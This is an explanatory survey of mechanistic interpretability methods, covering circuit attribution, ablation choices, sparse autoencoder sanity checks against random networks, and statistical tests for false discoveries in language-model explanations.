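A connection's score is the effect of an earlier feature on a later one, multiplied by the later feature's effect on the output. For example, say the later feature rises by 3 for each unit the earlier one rises, and the output rises by 0.5 for each unit the later one rises. If the earlier feature falls by 2, the connection scores −2 × 3 × 0.5 = −3. Marks and others used integrated gradients for more accurate estimates. When Rezaei Jafari and colleagues repeated the analysis on Pythia 70M, a very small model, RelP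 found circuits that reproduced the model's behaviour about as well as those found with ten-point integrated gradients. About 100 features accounted for most of the model's performance at matching verbs to subjects, while roughly 1,500 neurons were needed to account for half.

Removing the error terms for the residual stream severely damaged performance, so the features had failed to capture something necessary for that performance. Attribution methods can score an error term like any feature, but nobody can say what it represents.

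Anthropic's 2025 attribution graphs avoid the approximation by changing the model. The method replaces the MLP blocks with transcoders, networks that take an MLP block's input and predict its output using sparse features. For each prompt, it then fixes the attention weights and normalization factors at their values in the original model, and adds error terms so that the substitute's output matches the original's exactly. Only additions and multiplications by constants remain between one feature and the next. A connection's score is the earlier feature's activation times a fixed weight, and the scores sum exactly to the later feature's input. For example, a feature might receive 2 from one earlier feature, 1.2 from another, 1.5 from a token and 0.3 from error terms, for a total input of 5.

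The scores are exact for the substitute model on that prompt. They don't explain why the attention heads attended where they did, because the attention weights are held fixed. The transcoders may also compute the right output differently from the original MLP blocks. Researchers therefore test a graph by changing a feature in the original model and checking whether the output responds as the graph predicts.

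### One circuit for each task?

A circuit can pass such tests and still reveal little about a task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) used EAP-IG and RelP to find circuits for six tasks, including addition and science questions, in five models with about 2 to 4 billion parameters. They selected the top-scoring 10 percent of components for each of 1,000 examples per task. The components selected for at least half of the examples formed the task's circuit.

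They then measured two properties. Consistency is the share of a typical example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. Specificity is the drop in a task's accuracy when they disabled its own circuit, minus the average drop when they disabled another task's circuit.

| Units | Method | Consistency | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
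| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Circuits of heads and MLP blocks were stable across examples, but disabling the addition circuit harmed other tasks about as much as disabling those tasks' own circuits. Neuron circuits were more task-specific but less stable. Sparse autoencoder features didn't resolve the problem in Gemma 2 2B, where they were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent.

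Part of this follows from the size of the units. MLP blocks made up more than 90 percent of the EAP-IG circuits in the Gemma models, which have 26 MLP blocks and 208 heads. Ten percent of those 234 components is about 23, and any two sets of 23 MLP blocks chosen from the 26 share at least 20. Disabling nearly every MLP block would severely impair the model on any task.

The circuit also depended on the scoring method. The EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task shared only 23 percent of the components that appeared in either one, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks shared 56 percent. Whether a head counts as part of a task's circuit may therefore depend more on the scoring method than on the task.

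Even a simple task may not have a single circuit. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, scored more than 79,000 connections in Gemma 2 2B for 64 kinds of addition problem, defined by the number of digits in each operand. With a rank correlation threshold of 0.6, the circuits fell into about five families, with separate ones for problems where the first number was longer and those where the second was. Swapping the operand lengths could change accuracy by more than 20 percent, which supports this division. But the number of families depends on the threshold, and at 0.4 all the problems belonged to one family.

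Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Patching* that different ways of corrupting prompts for the same task can also produce systematically different circuits. Their method finds circuits without corrupted prompts by computing gradients on several paraphrases of each prompt and looking for directions the gradients share. On two small models it did about as well as the edge attribution methods or better, but they still tested each circuit by replacing its activations with corrupted ones.

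## Which failures of saliency maps recur in current interpretability research?

Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency maps on networks with random weights, and researchers have begun to run the same control on methods for explaining the internals of language models. Some of these methods also find meaningful-looking structure in random networks. Arbitrary baselines and conflicting explanations have recurred too, as has the practice of judging explanations by how they look. However, direct access to a network's components makes new checks possible.

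### Features in untrained networks

The sparse autoencoders (SAEs) that supply features for circuits have an encoder and a decoder. The encoder computes which features are active and how strongly, and the decoder rebuilds the activation by adding up one direction for each active feature. Researchers hope each feature will represent one recognizable concept, such as legal language.

Large SAEs have tens of thousands of features, too many for people to label, so researchers usually have a language model label them. The model reads the passages that activate a feature most strongly and writes a description. A language model then uses the description to predict where else the feature is active, and the accuracy of these predictions is the feature's interpretability score.

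In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on several versions of each model with random weights. They scored 100 features from each SAE. The scores of the trained and random versions overlapped for the largest model, but the random versions scored lower for the smallest. As a control, they gave the trained model a new random vector every time a token appeared, so that "cat" never had the same representation twice, and the scores fell to about the level of guessing.

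The random network in the control still retains information about its input. Suppose a model represents "cat" as (1, 0) and "dog" as (0, 1), and a random layer turns these into (0.3, −1.2) and (0.9, 0.4). The new numbers are arbitrary, but every "cat" still gets the same pair, so an SAE can learn a feature that detects it. "Activates on 'cat'" is then a correct description of the random network and very easy to apply. Like the outline of a digit in a saliency map, this description reflects the input rather than anything the network has learned.

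Heap and colleagues found signs of this when they measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread grew in later layers of trained models, while the features of random models stayed tied to one or a few tokens. Heap and colleagues accept that an SAE may describe a random network faithfully, and they conclude that a high average score doesn't show that the features came from learning.

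Replies in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* blame the scoring, because single-token features are the easiest to describe. One reply quotes a control that Anthropic ran in 2023 on a one-layer model with random weights. The researchers found many single-token features but could not make much sense of the others. Some methods pass the test. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for features in a model's raw dimensions without training an SAE. In untrained versions of Qwen 3.5-4B and Gemma 3-4B, none of 175 candidates reached its threshold. In an untrained Mistral 7B, 11 did, which the paper attributes to similarities between token embeddings that survive the random layers.

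Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomized part of the SAE instead. One version had a decoder with fixed random directions, and another had an encoder with fixed random weights. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, each decoder direction could move only while its cosine similarity with its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or more. Training adjusted everything else. The results for one common SAE design on Gemma 2 2B were:

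| SAE | Reconstruction | Description | Concept | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | – | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | – | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Reconstruction is the share of variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces. The description score is the language model's accuracy at predicting which passages activate a feature. The concept score is the accuracy of a classifier that uses the single best feature to detect a concept such as sentiment. Guessing gives 0.5 on both of these scores. The editing test measures how well an edit changes one fact, such as the country Paris is in, and how well it preserves other facts, then averages the two.

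The soft-frozen SAE nearly matches the trained SAE on descriptions and editing, but no baseline matches the trained SAE on everything. The paper's main comparison uses whichever baseline did best on each test. Across three layers in two models, trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of reconstruction, 21 of 30 for concepts and 20 of 30 for editing. The frozen decoder's editing score of 0.55 is poor, because an edit that changes nothing would score about 0.5 by preserving every other fact.

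The soft-frozen directions are also less random than their name suggests. For example, a direction can stay within the limit by combining 0.8 times its random starting point with 0.6 times a useful direction at right angles to it. Its cosine similarity with the useful direction is then 0.6, whereas two random directions in this model typically have a similarity of about 0.02 in absolute value. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the limit to 0.95, which still allows a similarity of 0.31, the editing score fell only to 0.68. The usual tests therefore barely distinguish a well-learned direction from one that is only slightly aligned with a useful direction. This supports the paper's conclusion, which criticizes the tests rather than SAEs themselves.

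### What replaces a disabled component?

Disabling a component raises the same problem as removing a pixel, because some value has to replace the original. Zero ablation sets the component's activation to 0, mean ablation uses its average over a reference set of prompts, and resample ablation uses its value on a corrupted prompt, as activation patching does. Li and Subramani point out that there is no reason to expect 0 to be a neutral value.

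Suppose a component's activation is 6 on the clean prompt, 4 on the corrupted one and 5 on average, and the output equals the activation. Zero ablation lowers the output by 6, mean ablation by 1 and resample ablation by 2. Zero ablation also removes whatever the component contributes to every prompt, even if it is unrelated to the task.

The choice of ablation method matters more when researchers test a whole circuit, because they disable everything outside it. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) uses resample ablation. When tested with mean ablation instead, its circuits for a code-documentation task in Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B scored 0, while one in Llama 3.2 1B still scored 0.92. The circuits that still scored well generally kept most of the network's connections, so there was less to replace.

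The choice of ablation method can also decide a paper's conclusion. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), circuits found on one group of inputs worked slightly better on that group than on others. This advantage was statistically significant in every model under resample ablation but in none under mean ablation, and it disappeared under zero ablation. The paper attributes the advantage to the replacement activations rather than to specialized circuits. However, accuracy was close to zero in some of the other tests, which makes a small advantage hard to detect.

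Zero ablation can make the wrong components look important. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) compared a circuit of attention heads in a Llama model with a set of heads labelled "near-zero". On several languages, keeping only the near-zero heads preserved the most accuracy, yet removing them did much less harm than removing the circuit. The paper suggests that other heads can perform the same function, or that the heads outside the near-zero set had been interfering.

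One reply is to treat the replacement as part of the claim. *Circuit Condensation* compares circuit sizes under a single replacement rule and does not claim that its circuits would work if all other activity were zero. The parallel with saliency maps is only partial, because a photograph rarely has an obvious alternative to compare it with, while a corrupted prompt can differ from the clean one in a single name. The result then has a definite meaning, though only for that pair of prompts.

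### Several explanations that fit

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found that the field's own criteria did not single out one explanation of a behaviour in their experiments. Several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. When they started from a proposed algorithm instead, several algorithms also matched the same network, and one algorithm matched several different parts of the network's internal space.

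*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper, gives a minimal example in which different circuits pass the same test. The input is 0 or 1, components A and B each copy it, and the output is 1 if either A or B is 1. To test a circuit, a researcher sets everything outside it to 0. A alone, B alone and the two together all reproduce the network's output perfectly. Preferring the smallest circuit rules out the pair but leaves A and B tied.

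Setting one component by hand separates the candidates. The table gives the outputs when X is 0:

| | A set to 1 | B set to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Actual network | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with A only | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit with B only | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit with both | 1 | 1 |

Only the circuit with both components makes the right predictions, so preferring small circuits would have led to a wrong answer. The example is easy because the two pathways are known in advance. In a large network, the hard part is finding interventions for which the candidate circuits make different predictions.

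Existing methods can return different circuits for trivial reasons. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) ran ACDC, which works backward through a network and deletes connections that seem not to matter. Changing only the order in which ACDC visited the attention heads within each layer produced substantially different circuits. Edge attribution patching does not use such an order, but its results changed with the names used in the prompts, which are irrelevant to the task.

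Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have the same weakness. Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. One SAE design reproduced about 67 percent of the variation in these activations but closely matched only 3 of the 3,200 features. Another design, TopK, recovered 99.9 percent of the features. When some features were much rarer than others, as is typical of real data, TopK recovered 43 percent and the other three designs recovered 7 to 9 percent.

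The results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) are partly reassuring. The researchers trained 96 SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations with different random seeds and counted a feature as recurring in another run if that run's SAE had a feature with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. The average feature recurred in about 75 percent of the other runs, but most features recurred either nearly always or almost never. Disabling the unstable features harmed reconstruction and next-word prediction much less than disabling the stable ones, even when the researchers disabled four times as many unstable features because they were active less often.

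The unstable features also occupied much the same region of the activation space in every run. Suppose one run finds three features along the axes (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another finds (2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3. No feature in one set has a similarity above 0.67 with any in the other, so none counts as recurring. But both sets span the same three-dimensional space and differ only in how they divide it. This is a milder problem than finding unrelated structure, but it still matters to anyone who labels or edits a single feature.

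Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite work in which a circuit's algorithm stayed fairly consistent across training and model size while the components implementing it changed. They suggest that if only the broader structure recurs, such as the algorithm, the explanation may belong at that level.

### Descriptions written and graded by language models

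People used to judge heatmaps by whether they looked sensible, and language models now often judge feature descriptions. One description from Korznikov and colleagues' partly random SAEs, "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals", sounds like a learned concept.

Automatically grading a feature's description is a stricter test than looking at a heatmap, because the description has to predict which passages activate the feature. A high score is evidence that the description fits the feature, but not that the model uses the feature or that an untrained network would lack it.

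A description based on the strongest examples may also fail on ordinary text. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) checked whether features active on a passage stayed active when it was paraphrased. They used TopK SAEs, which keep only the k highest-scoring features for each token. In GPT-2, rare features stayed active 64.5 percent of the time when k was 32 but only 49.7 percent when k was 128, although reconstruction improved. With a larger k, more features score close to the cutoff, where a small change in wording can push them out. Features nearest the cutoff dropped out 94.1 percent of the time, and those farthest above it 0.6 percent.

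Some rare features track the exact wording that a paraphrase changes, so their dropout is not a fault. Huang and colleagues also found that training the SAE to keep active features ranked above their closest competitors on paraphrases partly remedies the problem, raising the figure for rare features by 8.8 percentage points.

Automatic descriptions may still help researchers decide which features to test further. In the GPT-2 study, stable features had higher description scores than unstable ones. Using only the descriptions, GPT-5 could distinguish the two kinds with 88 percent accuracy, partly because descriptions of unstable features were more often about fragments of words.

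### Explanations as statistical estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because it did not correct for running many statistical tests. At the usual 5 percent threshold, 1,000 tests on noise produce about 50 false discoveries.

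The paper separates four ways in which interpretability research can go wrong:

- **Estimation error:** the result depends on the random seed, the data or the settings, or arises by chance among many tests.
- **Misspecification:** even the best explanation of the chosen kind fits the network poorly.
- **Non-identifiability:** incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- **Mismatch between measurement and claim:** a researcher shows, for example, that activations contain information about a concept, and claims that the network computes it.

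The paper considers non-identifiability the deepest problem, because collecting more data doesn't remove it. It proposes treating an explanation as a simplified model that answers questions about the network, such as what would happen if someone disabled a certain head. Under this proposal, researchers should state which questions they mean, what kinds of explanation they allow and how they measure error. They should also report their uncertainty and, if several explanations fit, all of them. Han and colleagues had already taken a similar view of attribution methods.

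The paper also turns the random-network control into a statistical test. A researcher applies the same method to B randomized copies of the network and calculates

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well as the trained network) / (B + 1)

If 3 of 100 copies do at least as well as the trained network, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. Twenty copies are enough to get p below 0.05, but only if none of them does as well.

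The paper tried this on probes, which are simple models trained to read information from a network's activations. Probes on every layer of BERT, a language model from 2018, predicted the sentiment of film reviews much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomized versions of BERT. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than the randomized versions. The other layers may still contain the information, since much of it is already present in the token embeddings and survives random layers. In Pythia 160M, probes for the locations of named places clearly beat the random baseline in the final layers.

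*Dead Salmons* calls this kind of test a low bar. An explanation can do better on the trained network than on every random one and still be one of many that fit the trained network. The paper overstates the test's protection when it says that full randomization leaves no such false discoveries, because a 5 percent threshold still lets through up to 5 percent of them. Its experiments cover only probes, so they don't show how often published circuits or SAE features would fail the test.

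### Objections, and what interventions add

*Dead Salmons* points out that many of the fixes so far, such as random baselines, are themselves statistical remedies, in response to the objection that these are faults of particular methods, which better methods will fix. The paper doesn't reject the view that a network really does carry out one particular algorithm, and so has a true explanation, but it notes that researchers still need evidence that distinguishes that algorithm from the alternatives.

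The paper argues that a test of whether an explanation is useful also needs a control and a measure of uncertainty, even if usefulness is all an engineer cares about. That is right if the claim is that the SAE's learned features made an edit possible. It matters less to someone who only wants the edit, since a partly random SAE that works equally well is just as useful to them.

Researchers can set any internal activation to any value and observe what follows, which is the strongest reason not to take the parallel with saliency maps too far. In the example with A and B, doing this settled a question that the network's normal outputs could not. Someone with only a heatmap can edit the input and run the model again, but can't tell from the output alone which internal pathway produced it. *Dead Salmons* itself counts full access as an advantage that interpretability has over other sciences.

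Interventions also have limits. Hu and colleagues compare them with songbird experiments in which temporarily silencing one brain region immediately disrupted singing, but birds with permanent damage to that region recovered. The sudden silencing had also disturbed other regions. Backup heads in language models cause a similar problem, because the measured effect of an intervention includes their compensation, which varies in size between inputs.

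They therefore recommend predicting what should change and what should stay the same before intervening. If a head supposedly copies the name "Tom", giving it the activation from a prompt about "Sam" should raise the score for "Sam". If the swap only lowers the score for "Tom", the head matters to the answer, but the experiment doesn't support the claim that it copies names.
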